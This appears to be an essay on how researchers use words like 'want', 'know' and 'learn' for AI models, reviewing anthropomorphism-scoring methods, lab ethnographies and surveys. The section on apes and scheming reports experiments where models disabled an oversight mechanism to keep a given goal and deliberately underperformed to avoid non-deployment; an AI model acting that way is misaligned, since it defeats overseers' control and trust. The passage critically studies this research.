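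*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why such cases are hard to resolve. People can reasonably guess what an animal wants, such as food or a mate, and use that to infer what it believes. With a language model, they are often uncertain about both its goals and its beliefs. A chatbot that gives a false answer may have the correct information and aim to mislead, or have false information and aim to help. In ordinary conversation, what a language model does is not strongly distinct from what it says, so researchers can't check its words against its conduct as they would with a person. The paper adds that many similar sets of beliefs and goals might predict the same behaviour, and that there may be no fact about which set a system has.

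This last point is the most serious objection to the idea that the words name a property. If two descriptions predicted the same behaviour in every possible situation, no behavioural test could distinguish them. But most rival descriptions predict different behaviour in some situation, as "seeking the coin" and "seeking the right-hand wall" did. A researcher who suspects role-play can give the model a different character, or none, and see whether the aim remains. If it disappears, she can still say that the model with the original prompt was goal-directed. This may be what matters in practice if the system can spend money or delete files, because a model with access to a bank account would have much the same effect whether it was playing a thief or actually wanted to steal.

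### Apes, scheming and controls

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that researchers often attribute goals to models on weaker evidence than this. It compares research on "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people intended, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

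Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Observers took such episodes as evidence that apes could combine words into new meanings, but they didn't work out how often impressive combinations might occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was only a series of requests for an orange, with no grammar, and Nim may have learned just that making many signs brought food sooner.

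Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the study of scheming. They want researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions, state their theories more clearly and avoid mentalistic language that the evidence doesn't support. They think the methods used so far can't support strong claims either way about whether models can scheme, and that the possible risks are a reason to improve them.

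In one experiment they describe, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve that goal "at all costs". The model then came across information suggesting that its developers had a different goal, and that it could achieve the goal it had been given by disabling an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes did so. One description of this is "It schemed to protect its goal". A more mundane one, which would correspond to Terrace's explanation of the signs, is "It followed a very emphatic instruction". Running the scenario again without the instruction would help show which description is right, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

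One reply to this criticism is that some of the studies already include comparisons. In one that Summerfield and colleagues describe, a model did worse when researchers told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of its questions correctly. A single well-documented case can also show that a model is capable of something, though not how readily it would do it unprompted. Summerfield and colleagues draw the same distinction between capability and propensity. They also accept that there are good theoretical reasons to expect some scheming, including the many human schemes in the text that models learn from.

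Models are also much easier to study than apes. A researcher can run the same scenario a thousand times and change one sentence of the instructions, which Terrace could never have done with Nim. The criticism is a good reason to doubt particular findings, but it doesn't show that goals are untestable, because asking for better controls only makes sense if the claim could turn out true or false.

### How far this is from wanting

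A positive result supports a claim about a particular goal in a particular range of situations. Langosco and colleagues could say that their program was trying to go right and expect it to do so on new levels of CoinRun. They would have no reason to expect it to go right in a different game, or to resist being switched off because that would stop it from going right.

Some philosophers require little more than this to attribute desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a belief as a representation of how the world is, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about or a ranking of such states. It finds good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires under these definitions, though it notes that others disagree. Behavioural scores don't quite establish even this kind of desire, because a system can behave as if it had a target without representing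 one. Researchers would also need evidence from inside the model.

In people, wanting usually involves more than goal-directedness. A woman who wants a job goes on wanting it between interviews, weighs it against living near her parents, and is disappointed if somebody else gets it. She may also wish she wanted it less. Researchers could test a model for some of these features, for instance by checking whether it pursues the same aim in separate conversations or gives up one aim for another. Disappointment is different because it involves feeling, which is not part of goal-directedness. Whether practitioners are more likely to say "wants" about systems with high goal-directedness scores is a separate question.

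## How often the words appear in research papers

Searching papers for words such as "want" and "know" is an unreliable way to measure how common intentional vocabulary is. A search for "decide" also finds sentences in which the researchers decide something, and "the model suffers on long inputs" is missed unless somebody thought to look for "suffer". Computational linguists have therefore written programs that score whole sentences, and have recruited people to read abstracts and label them. Their results show that human-like descriptions of systems have become more common in papers, but estimates of how common they are differ a good deal.

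### Scoring a sentence by its pronouns

English speakers generally use "he" or "she" for people and "it" for things. *ANTHROSCORE* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to measure how far a sentence frames a thing as human. It adapts a method that other researchers had used to detect dehumanising language in American political speeches about immigration.

One of their example sentences is "The machine learning model will start to become aware of the visual world." The program first replaces the system's name with a blank, which leaves "____ will start to become aware of the visual world." It then runs RoBERTa, a language model whose training consisted of filling in missing words. RoBERTa gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of belonging in the blank. The program adds up the probabilities of the human pronouns ("he", "she", "him" and "her"), and separately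 those of "it" and "its". The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sums:

A = ln (P_human / P_non-human)

Suppose RoBERTa assigns a probability of 0.15 to "he", 0.09 to "she", 0.08 to "it" and almost 0 to the other pronouns. The human pronouns add up to 0.24, three times the probability of "it", so the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of 0 means the two kinds of pronoun are equally probable, and a negative score means "it" is more probable. The program scores a whole text or field by averaging the scores of the sentences in it.

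Most sentences in research papers score far below zero. In a random sample of 300, the average was −3.28, so "it" was typically about 27 times more probable than "he" or "she". A field can therefore score higher than related fields and still mostly describe its systems as things.

### Six hundred thousand abstracts

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to the abstracts of 601,964 computer science and statistics papers posted on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers, between May 2007 and September 2023. They also used 55,185 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They looked for eight words for the things researchers build, such as "model", "system", "algorithm" and "network", and scored about a million mentions.

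The average score rose over the period in both collections. The rank correlation between the year and the average score was 0.54 for the arXiv papers and 0.63 for the computational linguistics papers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the average rose every year. In computational linguistics, the increases roughly coincided with the arrival of neural networks and then of large language models.

Part of the rise on arXiv comes from a change in what people publish. Of the ten largest categories, only machine learning showed a significant increase within the category, and the number of machine learning papers grew greatly. Suppose machine learning papers score −3 on average and all others −4. If machine learning goes from 10% of papers to 40%, the overall average rises from −3.9 to −3.6, even if nobody writes differently.

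Among the ten largest categories, language research scored highest, followed by computer vision. Papers that mentioned language models scored higher than papers that did not, and within them language models scored higher than other systems but lower than people. Programming languages, statistical methodology and multiagent systems scored lowest. The low score for multiagent systems is surprising, since the field studies what it calls agents, but "agent" was not one of the eight words, so a sentence such as "The agent is trying to reach the exit" would not have counted.

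Cheng and colleagues also scored 13,719 news headlines and opening lines that cited the arXiv papers. These scored higher than the abstracts in all ten categories, even when compared only with abstracts that journalists had cited. The news scores did not rise significantly over time, and language models did not stand out in them as they did in the research. Some of the gap may come from the difference in form, since a headline has less room than an abstract for datasets and methods, though journalists may well also exaggerate what systems can do.

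### "Try" and "aim", but not "want"

To see what drove the scores, Cheng and colleagues compared the verbs in sentences that scored above 1 with those in sentences that scored below −1. In the arXiv abstracts, "learn", "try", "attempt", "need", "aim", "plan", "decide", "deceive" and "fool" were more common in the high-scoring sentences. "Propose", "evaluate" and "compare", which usually describe what researchers do, were more common in the low-scoring ones.

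"Want" is not among the 50 verbs they display, which are the ones with the largest differences out of more than 100 that were statistically significant. It could be further down the list or too rare for a difference to be detected. "Know" was more common in low-scoring sentences. "Understand", by contrast, occurred 1.7 times as often in papers about language models as in other papers.

The system was the subject of the listed verb in only 55% of the high-scoring sentences. One of the published examples describes attacks "developed to fool" image-checking algorithms, where people are doing the fooling. The word "aim" marks high-scoring sentences on arXiv but low-scoring ones in computational linguistics, so looking it up won't show how often researchers attribute aims to models.

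### The count for 2023 and 2024

Because an average logarithm is hard to picture, *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) instead counts an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scores above 0. The count is mainly background to an argument about five assumptions behind the wording, but it is the most recent large one. It covers 158,847 computer science abstracts from January 2023 to December 2024 that mention a "system", "network" or "model".

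Over those two years, the share of abstracts with anthropomorphic language rose from 34% to 40%. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. By the same measure, the share in computational linguistics had risen from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. That field's rates were highest in research on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), ethics and dialogue systems.

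The graph of the 2023 and 2024 results does not match these numbers. Its vertical axis runs from 12% to 30%, so it cannot show 34% or 48%. The caption refers to abstracts with more than one anthropomorphic sentence, which would give lower values, but it also covers the graph for computational linguistics, which matches the text. Computational linguistics stood at 11% in 2022, and Cheng and colleagues had found language research to be the most anthropomorphic of the large fields, so a share three times as high for computer science as a whole a few weeks later seems unlikely. The lower values on the graph would fit better. The text and the graph both show the share rising, so the direction is more reliable than the level.

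Even the direction is somewhat uncertain, because an abstract with more sentences about models is more likely to contain one that scores above 0. If each such sentence has a 10% chance of scoring above 0, an abstract with four of them has a 34% chance of containing at least one that does, and an abstract with five has a 41% chance. One extra sentence per abstract could produce the whole increase. Ibrahim and Cheng do not report whether the number of sentences about models per abstract changed.

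### Counting by hand

In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) had people read and label about 600 abstracts from the long papers at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2022 meeting. Three science and engineering students spent around 100 hours each on the task. Each abstract received labels from two of the students, and an academic then reviewed every label.

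Of the 3,584 sentences, the readers judged 77.3% not anthropomorphic, 19.8% ambiguous and 2.9% explicit. A sentence is ambiguous if a specialist would correctly take it as a metaphor but a lay reader might not, as in "The model learnt the class labels". It is explicit if it describes the model as understanding, saying or knowing something. In 49 news articles about AI, 24.5% of sentences were ambiguous or explicit, only slightly more than the 22.7% in the papers, but 7.3% of the news sentences were explicit.

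The paper's summary gives the share of research abstracts with some form of anthropomorphism as 74%, but its table implies 64%, since 36.0% of the abstracts had no anthropomorphic sentence. Only 12.6% had an explicitly anthropomorphic one. Someone citing the paper could accurately report either that nearly two thirds of abstracts use anthropomorphic language or that 97% of sentences contain no explicit anthropomorphism.

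An earlier count from the same conference gave a lower figure. Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, read the first 100 abstracts, found 81 that dealt with language models, and judged 32 of those (39.5%) anthropomorphic. They counted even phrases such as "the model solves the problem" and "the model uses" a technique, because they held that the researcher really does these things. The later count reached 64%, though both covered papers from the same meeting and two researchers worked on both. This gap suggests that the result depends heavily on who is reading and what instructions they have.

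Shardlow and Przybyła's definition of explicit anthropomorphism also assumes that the language is wrong. It covers language that "unambiguously and erroneously" implies that a model has human capabilities, and the later project used their three categories. Suppose a researcher has shown that a model stores a fact and uses it to answer questions in several languages, and that altering the stored fact changes all the answers. If she then writes that the model "knows" the fact, she may mean something she has tested, but a reader following the scheme would still label her sentence explicit. The 2.9% therefore measures how often certain phrases appear, and nobody checked the systems to see how many of those phrases were errors.

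### What the scores pick up

AnthroScore's results correlated only weakly with the human readers' labels. Shardlow and colleagues scored each abstract by counting an ambiguous sentence as 0.5 and an explicit one as 1, then averaging. The correlation between these scores and AnthroScore was 0.19, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none, so AnthroScore accounted for roughly 4% (0.19 squared) of the variation in the human scores. AnthroScore was at a disadvantage because, unlike the other programs in the test, it had not been trained on the readers' labels. It also searched only for names of language models, so it would have skipped a sentence about "our framework". But even the best of the trained programs reached only 0.52.

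Cheng and colleagues had found better support in their own check, in which two of them labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. Sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. But the two labellers' initial agreement on the random sample was only 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It reached 0.87 after they discussed their differences and labelled the sentences again. They decided, among other things, not to count "learn" when it means capturing patterns in data. The program had no such rule, and "learn" is near the top of its list of high-scoring verbs.

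Some of its mistakes are easy to see in the published examples. One high-scoring sentence says that when a computing job arrives in a queue, the system "must decide whether to admit it or reject it". The system might follow a rule as simple as admitting a job whenever fewer than ten are waiting. "Decide" is clearly shorthand here, and an engineer could replace it with the rule. RoBERTa still assigns "he" or "she" a higher probability than "it" as the subject of "must decide", because in most English text the one who must decide something is a person.

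Another high-scoring example is a denial that large language models "actually think". It scores high because "think" usually follows a person, so "he" and "she" fit the sentence well. By contrast, a sentence about DeepMind making models that can mimic human cognition scored low. The measure detects the grammatical context of a term, so a sentence that criticises anthropomorphism can score much the same as one that embraces it.

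*AnthroSet* (Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer, 2025) tested AnthroScore on 600 passages chosen to cover different kinds of anthropomorphic phrasing, and AnthroScore missed most of them. It blanks out the whole noun phrase that names a system, so in "conscious AI systems" the word "conscious" disappears too. It recognised only about 2% of phrases such as "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities" and 11% of those that gave a system a human role, such as "AI coach". It seldom gave a high score to a passage with an anthropomorphic verb or adjective, but when it did, the score always matched the human labels.

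Lonke and colleagues applied the measure more strictly than Cheng and colleagues do, treating any score between −1 and 1 as a failure to recognise the phrase. They also had trouble agreeing among themselves, with a kappa of 0.39 on one set of passages and 0.22 on another. Kappa rose to 0.92 and 0.60 when they left out passages that anyone had found inconclusive. People can recognise the clear cases, but much of the vocabulary in research papers is less clear-cut.

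A program trained on human labels still makes many mistakes in identifying anthropomorphic sentences. In *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on individual sentences from scientific writing, and it reached an F1 score of 0.564. F1 combines the share of anthropomorphic sentences that a program finds with the share of its findings that are correct, so a program with 56% on both would score 0.56. Sentences that people labelled anthropomorphic typically contained words such as "learn", "achieve", "predict" and "can". But weather forecasters have long said that a model predicts rain, and few people would take this as a claim about what the model believes.

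These weaknesses matter less for trends than for levels, as long as the error rates stay the same from year to year. If a program always misses half of the anthropomorphic sentences, its count will still double when their number doubles. It is reassuring that a quite different program, Shardlow and colleagues' document-level one, also found a rise across 44,870 computational linguistics abstracts from 1991 to 2023, and at every conference they examined.

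But the errors probably changed, because the subject matter did. Ibrahim and Cheng's high-scoring verbs include "prompt", "train", "memorize" and "hallucinate", which are ordinary technical terms in work on language models. One abstract in Shardlow and colleagues' examples got a high score partly because it describes training a small "student" network to copy a larger "teacher", and mentions the student "enjoying 4 times faster inference". This means that the student network runs four times faster, and readers are unlikely to think it feels enjoyment. As more researchers work on topics with vocabulary like this, scores will rise whether or not researchers think about their systems differently.

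Almost all of this evidence also comes from abstracts. An abstract has to describe months of work in a paragraph, often to readers outside the speciality, so authors have good reason to write "learns to ignore" when the full description would take three lines. Later sections of the same paper may give the training objective and the measurements. Its authors talk differently again among themselves while working.

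### Habit and belief

The counts are good evidence of how researchers write. Statistical methodology and machine learning share many tools, yet machine learning scores higher. This probably reflects the norms of the two fields, as Cheng and colleagues argue. Someone who joins a machine learning group reads hundreds of papers in which models learn, fail and struggle, and writes her own in the same way. Reviewers expect it, and she may never have considered writing differently.

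A rise in the counts is harder to interpret. More people may have moved into fields where this wording is normal, or authors may be copying each other more. The systems have also changed, and "answers questions" describes a chatbot more naturally than it describes the grammar-analysis programs of 2007. Researchers may also have come to believe that their models know and want things, but each of the other changes would raise the percentages even if beliefs had stayed the same.

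Readers also can't infer a researcher's beliefs from a single sentence. A researcher who uses Tom Mitchell's definition of learning, another who follows Dennett, and a third who thinks that models learn much as children do could all write "the model learns to ignore irrelevant words", and their abstracts would get the same score. Shardlow and colleagues warn that anthropomorphic language can misrepresent what AI systems can do, but they also write of their own classifiers that "some learning took place in each instance". They acknowledge using such language and say they made no special effort to avoid it.

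A word's rarity is no easier to interpret. Authors might leave "want" out of their abstracts because they don't think models want anything, or because it sounds too informal for a published paper. Somebody would have to ask them what they would write instead to find out. These figures don't distinguish authors who can supply a technical description from those who have never thought of one.

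## What researchers mean by the words in the laboratory

Abstracts show what researchers are willing to publish, but finding out what they mean when they say a model "learns" or "wants" something requires listening to them at work or asking them. Anthropologists and sociologists have been listening to people who build AI systems since the 1980s, and other researchers have used questionnaires to study what AI researchers believe.

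Most of the observers were studying how people build such systems and recorded the words in passing. They report a good deal about "know", "plan" and "learn", but much less about "want" and "try".

### "Knowledge" among the builders of expert systems

An expert system is a program that gives advice on a narrow task, such as diagnosing infections, by applying a large set of if-then rules. These programs became popular in the 1980s. To write the rules, people called knowledge engineers, often graduate students, interviewed experts and tried to turn their answers into a form the program could use.

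Forsythe and Buchanan (1989), in *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, introduced an anthropological study, based at Stanford University's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, of how knowledge engineers interview experts. Diana Forsythe, the anthropologist of the pair, observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories. The paper gives examples of what went wrong in how the engineers interviewed experts and how they thought about the task.

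*Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy's short paper for a course on the history of computing, reports that the engineers thought the meaning of "knowledge" was almost obvious. They assumed it was something experts had and novices lacked, that it was in the expert's head, that he could put it into words, and that it applied everywhere. Social scientists would dispute all of this. A doctor who can tell from the doorway that a patient is seriously ill, but can't explain how, has knowledge that an interview would miss.

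Roy thinks the engineers' tools explain their attitude. Expert systems represent knowledge as formal rules, so people who write those rules all day come to think of all knowledge that way. If he is right, the engineers gave "knows" a technical meaning for programs and then applied that meaning to people. Critics of intentional vocabulary usually worry that the word makes programs seem more like people than they are, but in this case it would have led engineers to see a doctor's knowledge as a set of formal rules.

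Forsythe connects this attitude to a common failure. The builders said that their systems could "fall off the knowledge cliff", meaning that the systems gave good advice within their field and hopeless advice just outside it. A program with rules only for infections might prescribe antibiotics for heatstroke because the patient has a fever. The builders saw this as a purely technical problem, while Forsythe argued that their own unstated assumptions were also to blame. Her argument is plausible, but she could not compare these builders with others who thought about knowledge differently. Roy also objects that she overlooked other AI researchers, some of whom were writing at the time about how any representation of knowledge leaves things out.

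She studied what the builders meant by knowledge and by work, rather than whether they thought their programs wanted anything. But she also found that practitioners systematically left out parts of their own work when they described it, which affects any study that relies on asking people.

### Learning to speak AI

Philip Agre learned the vocabulary as a researcher at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where his work earned him a doctorate in 1988. He later became a social scientist. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) examines his proposal for a "critical technical practice", which treats AI as a mathematical form of philosophy, shaped by metaphors that might have been different. Agre described how he came to this view in a personal account published in 1997. He wrote from memory and said he understood much of it only in retrospect.

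By his account, the practical purpose of AI research was to build programs that people could describe in intentional vocabulary. An advance often brought a new word into the field, such as "planning" or "choosing". Researchers were annoyed when outsiders asked whether a program was really planning, because they cared whether anyone could define planning precisely enough to program it. Critics who disliked their definition were welcome to write another and get it working.

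Agre noticed that researchers relied on both a formal and an everyday meaning of these words. They could not program "planning" without a formal definition, but their sense of achievement also depended on the everyday meaning. A program that "plans a shopping trip" sounded like an accomplishment, and an invented word would not have had the same effect. Drew McDermott's suggestion of renaming UNDERSTAND as G0034 would therefore have taken away something researchers valued, even if the technical content stayed the same. This counts against the view that the words are only shorthand, because Agre's colleagues could paraphrase them on request but would not have been content to use the paraphrase.

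Agre also thought that the double meaning of "plan" limited what AI researchers could imagine. An influential book of 1960 by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram defined a plan so broadly that it covered almost any organised behaviour. In practice, AI researchers used the word for a data structure that a program steps through like a list of instructions. Suppose someone doubted that people make breakfast by following such a list, and suggested that a man fills the kettle because he sees that it is empty. Agre recalled that, to AI researchers, this sort of doubt sounded like denying that behaviour had any coherent order at all. He thought they moved between the broad and narrow meanings without noticing, and did not accuse them of dishonesty.

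He escaped the vocabulary partly by filling notebooks with detailed descriptions of everyday activities and making up names for what he saw. He used "hassles" for small troubles that keep coming back, such as cutlery slipping into the waste disposal while he washed the dishes. Once he had the name, he began to notice hassles in other activities too.

This is direct testimony that a word can change what a researcher notices, but it comes from one man, who had broken with the field he was describing. It also describes how he saw human activity, so it doesn't show that his colleagues held false beliefs about their programs.

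### Researchers who meant it literally

In the 1990s, researchers in a field called artificial life tried to reproduce the behaviour and evolution of living things in computers. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich did fieldwork among them at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. His dissertation, *Anthropology Inside and Outside the Looking-Glass Worlds of Artificial Life* (1995), reports their claim that life is a property of how matter is organised. If so, the matter could be silicon instead of carbon, and a pattern in a computer could be alive.

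Helmreich (2011) recalls in *What Was Life?* that many artificial life researchers claimed to be making new life in computers and robots, not only simulating it. When they called a program alive, they meant it literally, not as a metaphor or as shorthand for a technical description, because they had a theory on which it was true. Saying that something is alive is different from saying that it wants something, though, since grass is alive and few people think it wants anything.

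Researchers put other words in quotation marks when they spoke or wrote. This habit is one of the themes of Risan's *Artificial Life*, another ethnography of the field. His note on style separates the words researchers used plainly from those they normally put in quotation marks.

A speaker who adds audible quotation marks to "eats" when describing a dot on her screen is signaling that she doesn't mean the word literally. A program that scores abstracts could not detect this, and someone reading a transcript could do so only if the observer had noted her tone or gesture. The quotation marks are also ambiguous, since she might mean that the dot doesn't really eat, that "eats" is her colleagues' word and not hers, or that she expects the anthropologist to object.

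### Data, model or researcher

Emanuel Moss, an anthropologist, joined an applied machine learning laboratory for his dissertation and helped write one of its research reports. The report covered multi-task learning, in which a model trains on several related tasks together, a technique that companies had begun to use around 2018. According to Moss, the researchers nominated topics on a whiteboard, looked into them, presented their favourites to one another and narrowed the list before the report's author made the final choice. He thought the researchers were unusually willing to reflect on their own work. His account concerns how people decide what to build and does not record how they talked about models' aims.

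Engdahl (2025), in *Pixels and Weights*, recorded more of what researchers said. He spent about four years studying researchers in computer vision, the field that develops programs to interpret and generate images. He interviewed 36 people, spent a month observing an academic laboratory in the United States, and followed work at other laboratories through meetings, conferences and online records.

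At one meeting in the American laboratory, the group looked at an animation of a moving body that curved like a snake. Someone asked whether the S shape was in the training data or was "something the model has learned to generate". The researcher who had made the animation replied, "It's actually something I wrote myself," and added that they had not checked the training data.

In this exchange, the questioner was contrasting "learned" with "copied". If a model trains on recordings of people walking in straight lines and then produces a convincing curve, it has gained something from training beyond the recordings, but if the data contain the same curve, it may only be repeating an example. The question was therefore a technical one, which the group could have investigated by searching the data. The curve actually came from a line of code that a person had typed, though an outsider who saw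 only the animation might easily have credited the model.

Engdahl also quotes the remark that "a diffusion model has learned something about images", and another, about the numbers stored inside a model, that "it's just values". A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Researchers in the same field can accept both remarks, since the numbers could hold what the model has learned even though nobody can read it there. But a critic of intentional vocabulary could quote the first as a slip and the second as an admission.

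When something went wrong, the researchers looked for the part responsible. In one discussion of a reconstructed scene in which "the building becomes two buildings" in the background, they asked whether the cause was the data or the design of the model. Engdahl describes much of their work as trying to find out "what's doing what", for instance by removing a component and seeing what changed. One researcher told him that some experiments helped explain the behaviour of the black box, "but not necessarily why it works".

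Researchers in the laboratory gave people much of the credit for success. A "trick" is practical knowledge that makes training work, such as taking smaller steps when reconstructing a large scene, or saving copies of a model in case training later goes wrong. Researchers often know tricks that they don't think to put in their papers. A paper may report that the model learned to reconstruct the scene, but people in the laboratory remember who found the right step size. Researchers also talk about "hacks", and one of them explained that "hack" is disparaging while "trick" is neutral.

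Nobody in the exchanges Engdahl reports from this laboratory says that a model wants or is trying to do something. This is weak evidence that the researchers never talk that way, because Engdahl was interested in how they put models together and had no particular reason to write down a passing "it wants to". Their models also reconstructed rooms and predicted dance steps, and people who work with chatbots, or with programs that pursue a goal in a game, might have more reason to use such words. The messages between data scientists that Brooker and colleagues examined have the same limitation, since the data scientists' algorithm only sorted news.

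### Talk of magic

*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) collects published statements in which researchers compare deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to magic. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "still a kind of magic" in an interview. François Chollet of Google complained of "folklore and magic spells", and his colleague Ali Rahimi compared the field to alchemy. Pedro Domingos had already written in 2012 that machine learning required a good deal of "black art".

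Campolo and Crawford argue that such talk presents the systems as both mysterious and exact. They say it leads people to believe that a system can detect hidden facts about a person, and lets its makers avoid responsibility because even they can't explain how it works. Campolo and Crawford see the danger mainly in systems that succeed inexplicably, because these seem to have special powers, while a system that fails looks like a faulty product. They also cite Moss and Friederike Schüür, who argued that mythic metaphors make systems look superhuman by hiding the human work they depend on.

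The quotations are more varied than this argument suggests. Chollet and Rahimi used magic as a criticism because they wanted better explanations. Domingos was talking about the skills of developers. Russell gave at least part of the credit to the data, suggesting that some property of real-world images and sounds makes them easy for deep networks to learn from, and that nobody yet knows why. None of the four claimed in these remarks that a model wants anything. The remarks all come from published sources, so they show how prominent researchers address an audience, not how people talk while repairing a model.

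### What the simulated fly "cares about"

These studies come closest to "wanting" in research on fruit flies. Data & Society's *Simulated Flies* (2026) describes an ethnographer's work with one computational biologist, whom the ethnographer calls Rachel. Her laboratory trains models to predict what a fly will do next from its recent movements and a few coarse signals, such as what is ahead and whether it is touching something. Running such a model forward produces a simulated fly that walks, courts and finds food.

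Good predictions can be misleading because, as Rachel puts it, "models can be competent without being illuminating". A fly often does the same thing from one video frame to the next, so a model can get 99% of the signal right by repeating the last frame. But it would miss the moments when the fly turns to chase another fly, which are what a biologist wants to explain.

One researcher wants to find out which cues a model that simulates a fly "cares about" and then test them on living flies. The phrase has a fairly exact meaning here. If the model "cares about" the distance to another fly, changing that distance, or the signal inside the model that represents it, should change what the simulated fly does. Researchers can then change the same cue for a real fly and see whether its behaviour shifts as predicted.

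Here the intentional phrase "cares about" has been turned into an experiment, but it is unclear whose phrase it is. It appears in quotation marks in the ethnographer's narration, and not clearly in a sentence Rachel spoke. She may say it every day, or the ethnographer may have chosen it to describe what she does.

Rachel is also far from confident about the method. On a slide, she rated her confidence that researchers know how to do each step. Collecting the data scored 95 out of 100 and training a lifelike model scored 50. Working out what the model gets right and how it does so scored 10 each, and turning this into hypotheses and experiments scored 5 each. She is cautious about interpreting failures too. A simulated fly once passed through a real one, partly because the set-up did not let the real flies perceive it.

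### One way of talking in papers, another in conversation

Suppose a researcher writes that her model "learns to rank pages", tells a student that "it's just values", and complains over lunch that "it really wants to put Wikipedia first". The sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay gave reasons in their book *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984) not to assume that an unguarded remark, like the one at lunch, shows what the speaker truly believes.

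Gilbert and Mulkay interviewed 34 biochemists who studied how cells store energy, and compared what they said with their papers. In the papers, the scientists wrote as if their conclusions followed from the data and it hardly mattered who had done the experiments. Gilbert and Mulkay called this the empiricist repertoire. In the interviews, the scientists also used a contingent repertoire, in which beliefs depended on personality, friendships, skill and luck. One paper presented a new idea as the outcome of recent results from several laboratories. In an interview, a scientist recalled his senior colleague rushing into a seminar, pulling him aside and persuading him of the idea in about thirty seconds.

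Gilbert and Mulkay found that scientists' interviews were no more consistent than their papers. The scientists tended to attribute their own views to the evidence and their opponents' errors to stubbornness or poor technique, and those opponents did the same to them. How a scientist described an event depended on his purpose, such as defending a result or accounting for a mistake. An analyst therefore has no basis in the wording for treating either the interview or the paper as the sincere version.

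The reasoning behind the two repertoires applies to machine learning, although the repertoires themselves don't carry over neatly, because psychological words are common in papers as well as in talk. Researchers have to satisfy reviewers when they write a paper, but they talk in the laboratory for other purposes, such as finding a fault or cheering up a student. Engdahl's researchers could call the same component a trick or a hack, depending on whether they wanted to use it. The researcher at lunch may have been expressing a belief about her model or making a dull problem sound funny.

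This argument has a limit. If a researcher spends the afternoon checking whether a model favours Wikipedia or just long pages, she has shown what she took seriously, whatever she said at lunch. Gilbert and Mulkay would reply that an observer still needs somebody's account to know what the check was for. This is often true, but a record of her experiments depends much less on her choice of words than her remark at lunch does.

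### Asking researchers what they believe

In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, which asked researchers in natural language processing, the study of language by computer, about machine understanding. Of the 480 respondents, 327 were in the primary target group, researchers with at least two recent publications in the field's main venues. The organisers estimated that these 327 made up about 5% of all such researchers.

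One statement was that some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". In the target group, 51% agreed. Agreement rose to 67% when the model could also train on other material, such as images and sensor data. Only 36% agreed that tests using text alone could measure how well a model understands language.

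The 51% figure is too close to half to establish which side had the majority. Even a random sample of 327 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and these respondents were volunteers, so the true uncertainty is larger. The rise to 67% is more informative because it suggests that some researchers thought understanding required contact with the world beyond text, a consideration Murray Shanahan raised about "belief" later the same year.

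The wording also makes the statement easy to agree with. The model need not exist yet, it may have any amount of data, and each respondent decides what counts as "non-trivial". A researcher could agree because she thinks a future model might grasp meanings as people do, or because she thinks translating accurately is already a kind of understanding. She could also agree while thinking that no system in 2022 understood anything. The answers date from months before the release of ChatGPT, so they record earlier opinion.

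Katja Grace and colleagues came closer to asking about goals in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. About 82% of those who answered one question thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems in 2043 would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals". John McCarthy argued that people need the phrase "is trying" to describe a similar case, a machine that pursues a goal in a way nobody foresaw. But the survey question doesn't specify whose goals they are. Respondents could have been thinking only of systems that achieve a user's goal, such as a route planner that finds a surprising short cut.

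Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. The median estimate of the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist was 1% by 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. So at least half of the researchers thought it very unlikely that any system in 2024 felt anything. This is evidence against the suggestion that researchers who say "the model wants" must be crediting it with feelings. They may still credit it with aims, which need not involve feeling.

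None of these surveys asked researchers what they mean when they use the words at work. A questionnaire could show them a sentence such as "The agent is trying to reach the exit" and ask what wording they would accept instead, and what they would expect the agent to do if someone moved the exit. Their answers to the second question would reveal more about their meaning than their opinions on whether machines can try.

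### What each method can miss

Observers hear researchers use words in their work, where the words have consequences. Nobody designing a questionnaire would have thought to ask about the S shape, or to offer "I wrote it myself" as an answer. But an observer has to wait for a telling remark and can't be sure that it is typical. A questionnaire puts the same statement to hundreds of people, so their answers can be compared, but it takes the statement out of the work that gave it meaning. A researcher who has used "understand" for years to mean a score on a test may, when asked whether machines could understand, answer the philosophical question instead, without training in philosophy.

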